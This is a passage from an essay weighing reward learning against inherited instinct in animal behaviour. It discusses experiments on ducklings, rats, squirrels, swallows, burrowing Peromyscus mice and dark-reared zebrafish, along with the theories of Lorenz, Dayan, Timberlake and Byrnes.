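Later experiments supported Lehrman's argument better than Kuo's did, and *Development evolving* (Blumberg, 2016) describes several. Newly hatched ducklings are attracted to their mother's call, apparently without ever having experienced it. Gilbert Gottlieb found that this attraction depends on sounds the duck embryos make inside the egg, which shape their hearing. By changing what the embryos experienced, he could make hatchlings prefer the call of another species.

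April Ronca, Jeffrey Alberts and their colleagues tested whether rats need gravity to develop the reflex that turns them the right way up. They sent pregnant rats into orbit on the Space Shuttle and brought them back two days before they gave birth. When the researchers released ordinary newborn pups upside down in warm water, the pups turned over at once. Pups from the shuttle often didn't try, and sank to the bottom on their backs. After a week on Earth, they turned over normally.

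These results count against the idea that instincts develop from within, regardless of surroundings, but they do not support the reward view either. A duckling in an egg cannot approach its mother, so it cannot be rewarded for doing so, and the unborn rats were not practising turning over in water for a reward. Experience mattered in both cases, but neither animal learned the behaviour from its consequences or by example, so both behaviours are still instincts in the sense used here.

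Blumberg's account of a dog called Faith is better evidence for the reward view. Faith was born with short, useless forelegs and learned to walk upright on her hind legs. She cannot have inherited a programme for that gait. Blumberg concludes that all animals learn to use their bodies by the same process. But Faith's case shows only that a dog can learn an unusual way of walking when it has to. An ordinary puppy might inherit much more of its gait and still be able to learn a new one.

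### Where the fit comes from

Browne reports that Lorenz conceded in his 1965 book that no behaviour, taken as a whole, is strictly innate. He kept the distinction but applied it to information. A goose's pull suits the shape of an egg, and a hunting mantis aims correctly at its prey. Such a good fit is very unlikely to be an accident. Lorenz argued that, as with the calluses, the information behind it must have come either from natural selection among the animal's ancestors or from the animal's own interactions with its surroundings. He thought scientists have a duty to find out which of the two was responsible for each way in which behaviour fits the world.

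This is a good answer to Kuo. A heartbeat might explain why a chick's head moves, but not why the movement is useful for picking up food. Lorenz also made fun of the idea that an embryo could learn behaviour suited to a world it had not yet experienced. Gottlieb's ducklings seem to do that, but the sounds that prepare them come from duck embryos, so the information could still have come indirectly from their ancestors.

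The shuttle rats are harder to classify, because gravity affected their development during their own lives without their learning anything in the ordinary sense. Lorenz could count this as learning only because he defined the word to include every adaptive change in an individual's behaviour, a definition he himself called much too comprehensive. His second source of information therefore includes a good deal more than learning from reward.

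He then asked why learning usually improves behaviour. He answered, much as Batali and Grundy later did, that whatever picks out the acts to reinforce must itself have evolved. This is very close to the claim that animals inherit a reward function.

Lorenz also discussed an experiment in which Curt Richter offered rats the separate ingredients of a diet, including individual amino acids, and the rats chose a balanced mixture. Lorenz thought it very unlikely that rats had evolved a way to recognise each chemical, because probably no rat before Richter's had ever had to assemble its protein from separate amino acids. He suggested that a rat eats a little of each substance and remembers how it felt afterwards, though he called this untested. If he was right, the rats inherited a general way of telling good outcomes from bad and used it to learn what to eat.

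Lorenz, the best-known defender of instinct, thus explained some behaviour much as Sutton would, but he refused to explain all behaviour that way. Tinbergen and many other ethologists had come to think that practically all behaviour is adapted through both inheritance and learning, in varying proportions. Lorenz replied that all learning relies on inherited information, but he saw no reason to assume that learning plays a part in every inherited act. His example was starlings that had grown up without seeing the sun but could still use it as a compass.

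### Instincts that may have started as learning

According to *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz*, Lorenz at first held that experience does not modify instinctive behaviour and that flexible behaviour does not evolve from it. Robinson and Barron (2017), in *Epigenetics and the evolution of instincts*, propose that learned behaviour can evolve into instinct.

Some bees might need ten visits to learn that a certain scent means nectar, while others need two. If the fast learners leave more offspring, later generations will need less and less practice, until bees are attracted to the scent on their first flight. Selection may also stop earlier, at a slight initial preference for the scent that each bee then strengthens through experience.

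Selection only has to favour inherited differences in how early and how easily bees acquire the response; bees don't have to pass on what they have learned. Robinson and Barron suggest that these differences often lie in epigenetic mechanisms, chemical controls that change how active a gene is without changing its DNA sequence. These controls help stabilise circuits when an animal forms a memory and help build circuits during development. A change in when and where they operate could therefore allow a circuit that used to require experience to develop without it.

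Robinson and Barron also mention a more startling experiment, in which mice that had learned to fear an odour had offspring that were unusually sensitive to it. A report in The Scientist presented their whole proposal as being about this kind of inheritance, but they call such inheritance controversial and write that their hypothesis does not depend on it. This matters because, as Ashe, Colot and Oldroyd (2021) note in *How does epigenetics influence the course of evolution?*, many biologists think that epigenetic mechanisms contribute little to evolutionary change.

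The evidence for the proposal is still indirect. In bees and flies, the same circuits handle learned and innate responses to smells, and in rodents the circuits for learned and innate fear overlap. One would expect this sharing if instincts had evolved from learning, but also if learning had evolved from instincts, which is the more common view. Robinson and Barron also point to new innate behaviour in house finches that spread across North America, and in the songs of birds that moved into cities. To establish which came first, researchers would have to show that the first of these finches or city birds learned the behaviour their descendants now inherit.

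If the proposal is right about even some instincts, the rewards came before the inherited acts. The first bees could learn to visit the scented flowers only because they already found nectar rewarding. Their descendants would inherit both the taste for nectar and the attraction to the scent, and the two would normally lead them to the same flowers. If those flowers stopped producing nectar, bees that inherited the attraction might keep visiting them longer than bees that had only learned the scent.

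## The view that reward learning shares control with inherited responses

A bee that has learned to find nectar in unscented flowers may still feel an inherited pull towards scented ones. Where it flies will depend on how its brain combines the learned preference with the inherited one. Several theories hold that animals are often in this position because they learn from inherited rewards but also inherit some responses directly, and may keep those responses even when reward stops.

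### Three controllers

The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler put food on the far side of a fence from a dog. The dog ran round the fence and ate when he released it far from the food, but when he released it close to the food, it ran straight at the food and got stuck at the fence.

Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, explain such failures by competition between systems in the brain. Two of these systems are instrumental. The goal-directed controller works out what each action would lead to, while the habitual controller stores a value for each action, as Q-learning does, without working out the action's consequences. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015), in *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior*, illustrate the difference with rats that press a lever for sweetened water. After experimenters pair the water with a chemical that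 causes nausea, rats with little training stop pressing, but rats with a lot of training keep pressing for water they no longer want.

The third controller is Pavlovian. Once a light has regularly come before food, the animal approaches the light, and once a tone has come before a shock, it withdraws or freezes. Experience can attach these inherited responses to new signals, but it can't replace them with responses that would work better.

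The Pavlovian and instrumental controllers can have the same goals. If a rat can turn on the food light by pressing a lever, instrumental learning will make it press the lever, and Pavlovian learning will make it go to the light. Trouble arises only when going to the light is a mistake. Dayan and his co-authors then give each action a preference:

preference = (1 − ω)A + ωP

A is the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is, according to instrumental learning, than what the animal can usually expect in that situation. P is the strength of the inherited push towards the action. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much A and P each count towards the animal's preference for the action. The animal usually takes the action with the highest preference.

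Suppose a rat can go left to food or right to a light that used to accompany food. Instrumental learning favours left by 0.1 and the Pavlovian response favours right by 0.1. If the Pavlovian response has weight ω and instrumental learning has weight 1 − ω, the net preference for left is 0.1(1 − ω) − 0.1ω. Under the choice rule in Dayan and colleagues' maze simulation, the rat goes left about 92% of the time if ω is 0.2, half the time if it is 0.5, and 8% of the time if it is 0.8.

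Their simulated animal moved on an eight-by-twelve grid, with food just inside a fence and the light somewhere else. At intermediate values of ω, the result depended on where the animal started. If it started near the light, it usually went there first, and this happened from a larger area as ω rose. The simulation did not reproduce the behavior of Köhler's dogs because the researchers let the Pavlovian controller follow the best route to the light, taking the fences into account. They acknowledge that a real Pavlovian response would probably be cruder. They also used the weight to model pigeons that keep pecking a lit disc even when pecking loses them food.

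Dayan and his co-authors expect ω to be fairly high, because the inherited responses presumably served the animal's ancestors well. They think experience might also adjust ω. An animal that repeatedly did badly by approaching things could come to rely less on approaching them.

Inherited responses can also make punishment fail. Dayan and colleagues mention squirrel monkeys that bit the leash restraining them. When experimenters punished the biting, the monkeys tended to bite more. If biting is part of how these monkeys respond to pain, the punishment itself provoked more biting.

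### An inherited way of looking for food

The word "approach" leaves out much of what a hungry rat does. The psychologist William Timberlake learned this when he tried to build a lever for rats from scratch. In *Integrating niche-related and general process approaches in the study of learning* (Timberlake, 2001), he recalls that he had seen films of rats neatly pressing levers, but his own rats nosed under the lever, reared up over it, chewed it, tugged it and shook it. They treated it much like something they were trying to catch or eat.

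In Timberlake's explanation, food engages a *behaviour system*, an organised set of inherited ways of perceiving and acting that serves a function such as feeding. The feeding system has several modes. In general search, a rat looks for food at a distance. In focal search, it investigates a small area where food seems near, and in the next mode it handles and eats what it has found. After eating, it searches the same area again. Each mode makes the rat likely to perform certain movements and respond to particular things.

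On this account, a rat inherits the modes and the movements that belong to them. It learns which places and signals go with food, and so which mode to be in and what to direct its movements at. Learning can also refine the movements. Timberlake's account has no equivalent of ω. When a trained act conflicts with an inherited one, the outcome depends mainly on the rat's current mode, which depends on how close food seems to be. *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems* (2018) applies this to an ordinary experimental chamber. A rat that is ready to eat will tend to grab and bite a lever that sticks out, and to put its nose into the recessed food trough. A trainer who wants the rat to walk calmly away from a lever just before food arrives therefore wants an act that doesn't belong to the mode the rat is in.

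Timberlake also answers Roitblat's remark that levers and lit discs were lucky choices. He thinks experimenters tuned their equipment, adjusting it until the animals responded vigorously and reliably. Skinner described changing his apparatus repeatedly before he was satisfied. Timberlake suspects that Skinner also shaped the lever so that rats would press it with their paws instead of gnawing it. If he is right, experimenters had already discarded the levers that brought out other responses, and that is the only reason lever-pressing looks like an arbitrary act that reward can teach any rat.

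If experimenters have been using inherited foraging behaviour, some of it should appear even when it brings no food. Timberlake reports that rats came to run down a straight alley and learned to search a maze of radiating arms efficiently, though neither contained food. When he and his colleagues laid the arms flat on the floor, so that the rats could cut across, the rats still followed the arms. Exploring may be rewarding in itself, as it seemed to be for the hungry rats that explored instead of eating, and that would explain why the rats ran. It would not explain why they followed the arms, because they could have explored the room just as well by leaving them. To explain that, a defender of the reward view needs a reward for keeping to paths, which is close to an inherited policy.

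### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes instead divides the brain into a *learning subsystem* and a *steering subsystem*. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and the amygdala, starts with little knowledge and builds a model of the world during the animal's life. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The genome builds it with specific rules already in place, and it learns little or nothing. It calculates rewards and also triggers reactions directly. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone restated this division in a 2025 interview with Patel.

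Byrnes's *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), which shares its title with Glukhov's essay, explains why the steering subsystem should not learn from reward. If the circuits that calculate reward changed themselves to get more of it, the easiest change would be to calculate a high reward whatever happened. The animal would then have no reason to eat.

The two subsystems communicate through predictions. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes that the learning subsystem constantly makes one large prediction about how well things are going, which is roughly value in the sense used here. It also makes hundreds of smaller predictions about particular bodily events, such as tasting salt or feeling sick. The steering subsystem receives these predictions, along with information about the state of the body, and responds according to its inherited rules. It may make the heart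 race, or make whatever the animal is thinking of doing more or less appealing.

This changes what happens when a plan conflicts with an inherited response. According to Byrnes, an animal performs a voluntary act only if the steering subsystem currently gives the thought of it a positive value, while involuntary reactions such as crying can happen regardless of that value. His example is someone who knows that a narrow footbridge over a ravine is safe but turns back anyway. Dayan and his co-authors would say that the inherited response to danger outweighed the plan to cross, which still had a high value, whereas in Byrnes's scheme the prediction of danger can lower the value of the plan itself.

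Byrnes also doubts that a single reward signal could train a whole brain. If singing well is rewarding, a young bird learning to sing will tend to repeat its better notes. But a bird that sings badly gets little reward from practising, so it might look for food instead, even though it needs the practice most. He argues that birds solve this with separate signals. The circuits that control the notes get more reward when the song sounds better, while the circuits that decide how to spend time get more reward for practising when it sounds worse. So even behaviour learned entirely from reward may need more than one inherited reward function.

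### A disgusting taste becomes attractive

An experiment on salt helps to separate these ideas from simpler accounts of reward learning. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested twelve rats that had never been short of salt. From time to time, a metal lever came out of the cage wall while a sound played. A tube then delivered water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. Touching the levers did not affect what the rats received.

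The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that produce the bodily signals of a severe lack of sodium. The next day, the experimenters presented the levers again, but without any liquid.

The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. None of them had yet tasted salt when their bodies were short of it. They pressed the lever down over ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the lever that predicted nothing.

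Later that day the experimenters gave the rats the salt water again, and the rats now licked as they would for something pleasant. But tasting the salt did not make the lever any more attractive. After several days with normal sodium levels, the lever lost most of its attraction, although the rats had not tasted the salt water again.

The update rule from the rat in the corridor cannot produce this. Suppose the taste of the salt water has a reward of −1, and the lever's value has settled at −1 too. Only new experience can change that value, so it is still −1 after the injection, and the rat should retreat when the lever comes out the next day. As no salt water follows, the value will then rise toward 0 (to −0.5 and then −0.25 with a learning rate of 0.5) but never above it, so at best the rat should stop avoiding the lever.

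Counting "lever while short of salt" as a new situation doesn't help. If the new situation starts with a value of 0, the rat should be indifferent, and if the rat carries over what it learned before, it should stay away. A rat that plans can predict that salt will follow the lever, but it will still expect something disgusting if it judges the taste by remembering earlier tastes.

The rats must somehow have applied a rule like "salt is good when the body lacks it" to a taste they only expected, and they had had no chance to learn that rule about such strong salt. The experiment is therefore a serious problem for stored values, but it is some of the best evidence that rats inherit a reward function, because the change overnight was in how good salt would be.

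### Rival explanations of the salt result

Robinson and Berridge explain the result by *incentive salience*, the power of a signal to make an animal want what it predicts. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, traces the idea to two psychologists. Dalbir Bindra proposed that signals for rewards take on some of the rewards' own attraction, and Frederick Toates added that this attraction depends on the current state of the body. Zhang, Berridge and others put it into an equation in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). In the version for salt, the attraction of a signal is

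Ṽ = r + log κ + γV′

where r is the remembered value of what the signal predicts, γV′ is the discounted value of whatever comes later, and κ stands for the state of the body and brain. In the state in which the rat learned about the lever, κ is 1 and log κ is 0. If r is −1, nothing comes later, and a lack of sodium raises κ to 7.4, then log κ is 2 and the lever is suddenly worth +1.

That describes the reversal, but κ must apply specifically to salt, because the lever that predicted nothing did not become attractive. The inherited knowledge that salt is good for a depleted rat must be in whatever sets κ, which the equation does not include.

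Gęsiarz and Crockett treat the rats' approach as a Pavlovian response, which animals make only when they currently want the predicted outcome. Another possibility is that reward itself depends on bodily need. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) describes an otherwise fairly ordinary reinforcement learner with a drive that grows as the body moves away from a healthy balance. The drive explains why salt tastes good to a sodium-depleted rat. The learner could explain the rats' first approach too, but only if it applied the drive to a taste it has not had yet.

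Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem predicted salt in the same way before and after the injection. In his account, the steering subsystem has an inherited rule that gives an expectation of salt a positive value when the body lacks sodium, so the same prediction became positive after the injection. He admits that the rats may instead have generalised from ordinary life, since they had probably been slightly short of salt at times and had eaten slightly salty food. He thinks this is less likely but worth checking.

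Any of these explanations must also account for a second set of experiments, in which rats did not adjust. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then tested the rats when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty strongly preferred the lever. Apparently the others did not know that sugar water would be especially good when they were thirsty. Robinson and Berridge note that rats have also failed similar tests with salt.

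This looks like a difference between Pavlovian and instrumental learning, and Robinson and Berridge emphasise that their rats had a distinct signal that could become attractive. Byrnes thinks delay matters more. The salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, whereas Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to press the lever, walk to the drink and push open a flap. He thinks predictions of particular bodily events fade quickly over such delays, while the general prediction of value extends over much longer ones.

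Balleine's observations of rats support this view. Rats trained to press a lever while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but seldom opened the flap to get the food. Rats trained while full pressed slowly when they were hungry, but opened the flap often. The rats had to do both to eat, but only opening the flap, the act closer to the food, depended immediately on how hungry they were.

Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that night. The next morning he went looking for more watermelon, and felt nauseous only when he got close enough to the stalls to see it. Byrnes added in 2026 that he had oversimplified this point, because people can evidently feel sick just from thinking about a food.

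A supporter of separate controllers can still say that opening the flap was a Pavlovian approach to food and only pressing was instrumental. Experimenters could test this by cancelling the food whenever a rat opened the flap and giving it freely when the rat left the flap alone. If the rats had opened the flap because this got them food, they should learn to stop, but if the response was Pavlovian, they should keep opening it.

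An experiment by Dickinson and his colleagues in 1983 points towards shared control on either theory. One door in a cage led to salt water and another to plain water. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt door and the plain door opened by itself; for others it was the reverse. When the experimenters later made the rats short of salt and sealed the doors, both groups pressed equally often, so the rats whose lever had brought salt showed no sign of pressing for that reason. The expectation of salt did affect the rats, though, because they pressed more if they had had more salt water in training. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself made them expect salt, and that this encouraged them to do whatever came to mind, which was often to press the lever.

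He explains the nibbling in the salt experiment just as loosely, saying that the rats did something fairly arbitrary because nothing they could do would bring salt. Timberlake's theory fits the details better, because rats sniff, grasp and nibble food. Robinson and Berridge's rats all behaved like this, including those that had earlier tended to go to the food dish instead of the signal. However, the liquid went straight into their mouths, so there was no dish to go to. The rats had also been nibbling the sugar lever for days, and the experimenters concede that this may have made it easier for the rats to find another lever attractive. This doubt applies less to studies that used flavours, in which rats that had drunk salt mixed with a sour or bitter liquid later sought out the sour or bitter liquid by itself when they were short of salt.

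### What would count against shared control

A theory with three controllers and an adjustable weight, ω, can describe almost anything. A theorist can attribute a rat's adapting to a change to the goal-directed controller, its persistence in a learned behaviour to habit, and its persistence in an unlearned one to the Pavlovian controller. The theorist can also choose ω after seeing the result. This is the same weakness as inventing a reward for every behaviour. Dayan and his co-authors acknowledge that they had to settle many details with little data.

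The theory becomes much easier to test if researchers identify the inherited response before the experiment. Habits and Pavlovian responses are easily confused because both are automatic and neither depends on the consequences an animal expects. Gęsiarz and Crockett say that researchers who call a response Pavlovian must show that it is inborn, and a rearing experiment could do that. Researchers should also estimate ω once and then keep the same value. In the maze, the value that fits an animal's choices from one corner ought to predict where it goes from the others.

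Evidence about the brain can rule out some versions as well. Robinson and Berridge found that the salt lever and a lack of sodium together greatly increased activity in the nucleus accumbens, more than a lack of sodium alone did. This region receives dopamine, and many researchers regard it as central to wanting. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors there had no effect on rats' appetite for salt. Any explanation in which the appetite depends on dopamine in that region is therefore hard to defend. The attraction of a signal for salt might still depend on it, since being drawn to a lever is different from wanting salt.

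Dayan and colleagues' riskier prediction is that Pavlovian responses should interfere more with habits than with plans, because an animal that plans can foresee the losses the interference will cause. Damage to brain areas that shift control between planning and habit should therefore change the amount of interference. Other theorists expect more interference with plans than with habits.

Rigoli, Pavone and Pezzulo (2012), in *Aversive Pavlovian Responses Affect Human Instrumental Motor Performance*, looked for such interference in 38 people. A ball crossed a screen, and the volunteers had to press a button while it was inside a circle. One colour meant that a mistake would bring an electric shock. In the first block of trials, the threat of a shock raised the share of correct responses from 46% to 50% with a slow ball, but lowered it from 32% to 27% with a fast one. In the second block,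 when the volunteers were more practised and presumably relied more on habit, the threat again lowered accuracy with a fast ball by about five percentage points. These averages do not favour either prediction, although the researchers concluded from their full analysis that training did affect the interference. A fast ball also made the task harder and shocks more frequent, and the averages alone cannot separate these effects.

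At least one prediction based on behaviour systems seems to have failed. In some experiments, pigeons prefer an option that gives them less food but signals in advance whether food is coming, while rats often choose the option with more food. The psychologist Thomas Zentall and his colleagues suggested that the lit discs used as signals put pigeons into focal search, whereas the lights and tones in many rat experiments produced only general search. If so, rats should choose as badly as pigeons when the signals are levers. *Rats' performance in a suboptimal choice procedure implemented in a natural-foraging analogue* (2024) cites several studies in which the signals were levers and rats still chose the option with more food. Zentall's explanation could still be right if levers are poor at triggering focal search, but researchers would need to show that from how rats behave around levers in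 other experiments.

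## Behaviour that appears without a chance to learn it

The Austrian ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt tested whether squirrels inherit their nut-burying routine or learn it. He raised European red squirrels alone, on liquid food, in cages with bare floors, so that they never handled a nut, touched earth or watched another squirrel bury anything. When he later gave them nuts, they ate some and carried others about. A squirrel would scratch at the floor in a corner, put the nut down, push at it with its snout, and then sweep and pat over it with its forepaws, even though there was no earth to sweep and the nut stayed in full view.

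Nut burying has three parts to consider separately: the movements (scratching, pushing and patting), the occasion that sets them off (such as having a nut to spare), and the useful adult form (hiding the nut well and being able to find it again). Eibl-Eibesfeldt's squirrels apparently inherited the movements and the tendency to make them on the right occasion. They were tested on a bare floor, so the test could not show whether they would have buried nuts well in a wood.

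The useless patting is hard for the reward view to explain, because these squirrels had never eaten a buried nut. They could scratch and push at other things in their cages, so they may have practised some of the movements separately. But it is hard to see how they could have learned to combine the movements when they had a nut. A reward for the burying movements themselves would explain no more here than it did for the goose's pull.

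Squirrels need practice to open nuts. Eibl-Eibesfeldt found that inexperienced squirrels gnaw and pry at a nut much as adults do, but score the shell in all directions. Experienced squirrels cut along the grain and crack the shell with far less work. They inherit the movements but have to learn to use them efficiently, and the kernel is an obvious reward for improving.

### Flying and grooming without practice

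Bad flying has painful consequences, so flight is the sort of skill that reward learning ought to produce. In the 1870s the British naturalist Douglas Spalding shut five young swallows in a box hardly bigger than their nest, too small for them to stretch their wings. Their parents fed them through its wire front. One bird died, and Spalding released the other four one at a time after their feathers had fully grown. Two flew unsteadily, though one of these still made a wide circuit. The other two steered round a tree and over a hedge, and Spalding could see no difference between how they and adult swallows avoided obstacles.

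The birds could see adults flying, but watching would hardly have taught them which muscles to use. However, Spalding had only four birds, judged them by eye, and had no comparison group of swallows the same age that had been free to practise. Two of his birds were unsteady, which could have been due to lack of practice or to weeks in a cramped box.

In an experiment reported in 1939, J. Grohmann kept some pigeon nestlings in narrow tubes that held their wings against their bodies, while others of the same age could flap. When the free birds had begun to fly, he released the confined ones, and they flew about as well. The pigeons evidently did not need to practise flapping to reach this standard. However, a pigeon in a tube can still tense its wing muscles, and a short flight does not test finer skills such as landing in a gusty wind.

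A mouse normally washes its face by drawing its forepaws over it in a series of strokes, licking the paws between strokes and shutting each eye as a paw passes. John Fentress, who studied how movement develops, amputated the forelimbs of newborn mice and reported in 1973 that they later moved their stumps and shoulders in much the normal pattern. They licked at the air when a paw would have been in front of the mouth, and shut an eye when the missing paw would have crossed it.

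These mice had no paws, so they could not have learned to shut an eye from poking it with a paw. They could still feel their shoulders and stumps move, so Fentress did not show that grooming happens without any feedback. His result is about the movement and its timing. Because the strokes cleaned nothing, it does not show how well an inexperienced mouse with paws would wash.

### Burrows dug by fostered mice

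The best-studied case is burrowing in two North American mouse species that can interbreed. The deer mouse, *Peromyscus maniculatus*, digs a short tunnel to a nest. The oldfield mouse, *Peromyscus polionotus*, digs a long one, then adds a second tunnel that rises from the nest and stops just below the surface. If a snake comes in by the entrance, the mouse can break out through the second tunnel. *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*, by Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra, reports that wild oldfield burrows at eight sites averaged 181 cm in total length. Burrows were shallower in silty soil, but not detectably shorter.

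Adult laboratory mice that had never encountered sand also dug the burrows typical of their species. Weber and colleagues put each mouse alone in an enclosure with about 700 kg of packed sand for two nights, on three occasions. Total burrow length did not change detectably from one test to the next. If the mice had learned to burrow because it was rewarding, their first burrows should have been worse than their third.

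The mice might still have learned something from their parents. Metz, Bedford and colleagues tested this in *Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice* (2017) by swapping 18 deer mouse pups and 16 oldfield pups between the species one or two days after birth. They tested each pup once, alone, at between 19 and 31 days old. Of the 14 fostered oldfield mice tested at 21 days or older, 12 dug complete burrows. Half of the fostered oldfield mice dug escape tunnels, compared with 41% of those raised by their own parents. None of the fostered deer mice dug one. The sample is small, but the small difference in length between fostered and ordinary oldfield burrows was the opposite of what learning from deer mouse parents would produce.

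Metz and colleagues point out that fostering cannot remove the effects of the womb, but their hybrids largely deal with this problem. All the first-generation hybrids had deer mouse mothers and oldfield fathers, yet 10 of the 11 tested as juveniles dug complete burrows, and 4 dug escape tunnels. None of 16 young deer mice did either. Digging early and adding an escape tunnel therefore do not depend on developing in an oldfield mother's womb.

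The length of the tests leaves a more serious loophole. Each young mouse had 14 to 17 hours in the sand, enough for a good deal of trial and error, and the researchers measured what it had dug by the end. Suppose oldfield mice inherit a stronger liking for being enclosed. A mouse might scrape a hollow, feel a little better, dig further in, and finish the night with a long burrow that it had learned to dig. Metz and colleagues suggest that the species may differ in their drive to burrow. All but 3 of their 97 juveniles at least scratched out a hollow, so young deer mice can evidently dig some days before they build a burrow.

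The escape tunnel is much harder to explain this way, because it brings the mouse little obvious benefit until a predator arrives, and no predator came. Some oldfield mice dug one at 19 days old, five days before the usual age of weaning.

The breeding experiments also count against the idea that a single liking for enclosure explains the burrows. Weber and colleagues crossed first-generation hybrids back to deer mice and tested 272 of the offspring. Tunnel length was only weakly related to whether a mouse dug an escape tunnel. Some mice dug long burrows without one, and others dug short burrows with one.

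The proportions give a rough idea of how many genes are involved. In this cross, a mouse has a one-in-two chance of inheriting the oldfield version of any particular gene that its hybrid parent carries. If a long entrance tunnel required oldfield versions at three places on different chromosomes, the chance would be

½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛,

or 34 mice out of 272. In fact, 36 dug entrance tunnels as long as those of oldfield mice. Escape tunnels appeared in 46% of the mice, close to the half that one gene would give.

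The researchers compared the mice's DNA with their burrows and found three regions associated with entrance length, on linkage groups 1, 2 and 20. Linkage groups are sets of markers that tend to be inherited together, and here they correspond to chromosomes. The oldfield version of each region added about 3 cm. A fourth region, on linkage group 5, made mice 30% more likely to dig an escape tunnel. The genetics is more complex than the tidy ratios suggest, because the three length regions together accounted for only about 15% of the variation in tunnel length, and the fourth for about 6% of the variation in escape tunnels. Other genes and chance differences in digging must account for the rest.

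Metz and colleagues found that one of these regions may also affect when a mouse starts burrowing. In a separate group of 60 backcross mice, about 65% of those with the oldfield version of a marker on linkage group 2 dug burrows by 24 days of age, compared with 39% of the others. As adults, the mice with the oldfield version dug burrows about 6 cm longer than the others did. A lasting difference in the drive to dig would explain both effects. That drive could be an inherited reward that makes digging or its results feel better to some mice than to others, or it could make the mouse dig directly.

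In *A single genetic locus lengthens deer mouse burrows via motor pattern evolution*, Harringmeyer, Hu and colleagues (2023) filmed mice for an hour as they dug into a sand-filled tube with a transparent side, which let them separate the drive to dig from the movements used. Oldfield mice started sooner than deer mice and spent more time digging. Both species used the same six movements, but kicks with both hind legs, which fling loose sand backwards, made up about 30% of the oldfield mice's digging movements and less than 3% of the deer mice's.

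The researchers then bred deer mice that carried one stretch of oldfield DNA, less than 0.5% of the genome. Mice with one copy dug burrows averaging 13.6 cm, compared with 11.0 cm for siblings without it. In the tube, mice with the oldfield DNA did not start digging detectably sooner or dig for detectably longer, but hind kicks made up about 7.6% of their movements, compared with 4.2% for mice without it.

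The effect is small, and digging time may have changed without the study detecting it. But the result suggests that evolution can change which movement a mouse uses without making it keener to dig. A defender of the reward view could answer that mice learn to kick when sand piles up behind them in a long tunnel, but the films make this less likely, because the mice began kicking while their burrows were still short. Hu, York and colleagues (2022), in *cis-Regulatory changes in locomotor genes*, also link the species difference to the control of movement. They found evidence of selection on the regulation of genes that affect coordination in laboratory mice, and some of those genes lie in regions associated with burrow length.

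These mice make the digging movements in the right situation and produce something close to the useful adult burrow, without parents to copy or earlier practice in sand. An inherited reward might still help keep an oldfield mouse digging through the night, but it would have to work alongside an inherited preference for particular movements.

### Zebrafish raised without nerve impulses

A mouse in a bare cage still practises walking, scratching and other movements before anyone tests it. Experiments on zebrafish have removed nearly all such practice. A young zebrafish turns and swims to the left when the scene around it moves left, which helps it stay in one place in a stream. This *optomotor response* requires the fish to see the movement, work out its direction and steer to match.

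Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024), in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, raised zebrafish in complete darkness. The fish hatched, swam for several days and first saw light six days after fertilisation, when they were tested with stripes that moved left or right. On the first trial, they made a median of 94% of their turns in the correct direction. Over all trials the figure was 94.9%, compared with 96.7% for fish raised in normal light. The dark-reared fish had practised swimming, but they could not have learned from its visual effects which way to turn, so the link between the stripes' motion and the direction of the turn must have been inborn.

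In the main experiment, the fish could not practise swimming either. The researchers kept embryos in tricaine, an anaesthetic that blocks the sodium channels on which ordinary nerve impulses depend, from 36 hours after fertilisation until the sixth day. Treatment began before spontaneous activity normally starts in the fish's visual system, and the fish did not move while it lasted. After removing the drug, the researchers tested fish at different stages of recovery and kept them in the dark until the later tests.

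| Time after removing the drug | Median share of turns in the correct direction |
|---|---|
| First hour | 55% |
| About 2 hours | 75% |
| About 6 hours | 89% |
| About 24 hours | 93% |
| Fish never anaesthetised | 96% |

The fish were barely following the stripes at first, since 50% would be chance. Their improvement could have come from learning or from the drug wearing off. To find out, Barabási and colleagues recorded activity across the brains of three fish as they came out of anaesthesia for the first time. Cells tuned to one direction of movement were selective as soon as they began to respond. If experience had been shaping the circuits, these cells should have responded to movement in any direction at first and become more selective later. Recovery took longer than in fish that had spent only an hour in the drug but followed the same pattern, which fits an anaesthetic clearing slowly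 from the body.

Many of the treated fish had hunched backs or uninflated swim bladders, and even after long recovery the treated fish swam in bursts less than half as often as untreated fish. The researchers think the deformities contributed to the reduced swimming, but the circuits that time swimming may also need activity to develop fully. Tricaine also leaves some communication between cells intact, including the spontaneous release of neurotransmitters and calcium signals that do not depend on impulses, so the experiment does not show that a brain can wire itself without any signalling between cells. This does little to help the reward view, though, because a fish that could neither move nor send ordinary nerve impulses could not try an action and learn from the result.

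Experience improves the response later. *Experience-dependent development of visual sensitivity in larval zebrafish* reports that between the fifth and seventh days, fish with visual experience responded more and more strongly to moving patterns, while fish without it hardly changed. Barabási and colleagues accept that raising fish in the dark can have subtle effects that show up in more demanding tests. The fish seem to inherit a working response that needs vision to reach full adult sensitivity. Vision could have this effect without rewarding anything, as exposure to sounds in the egg did for Gottlieb's ducklings.

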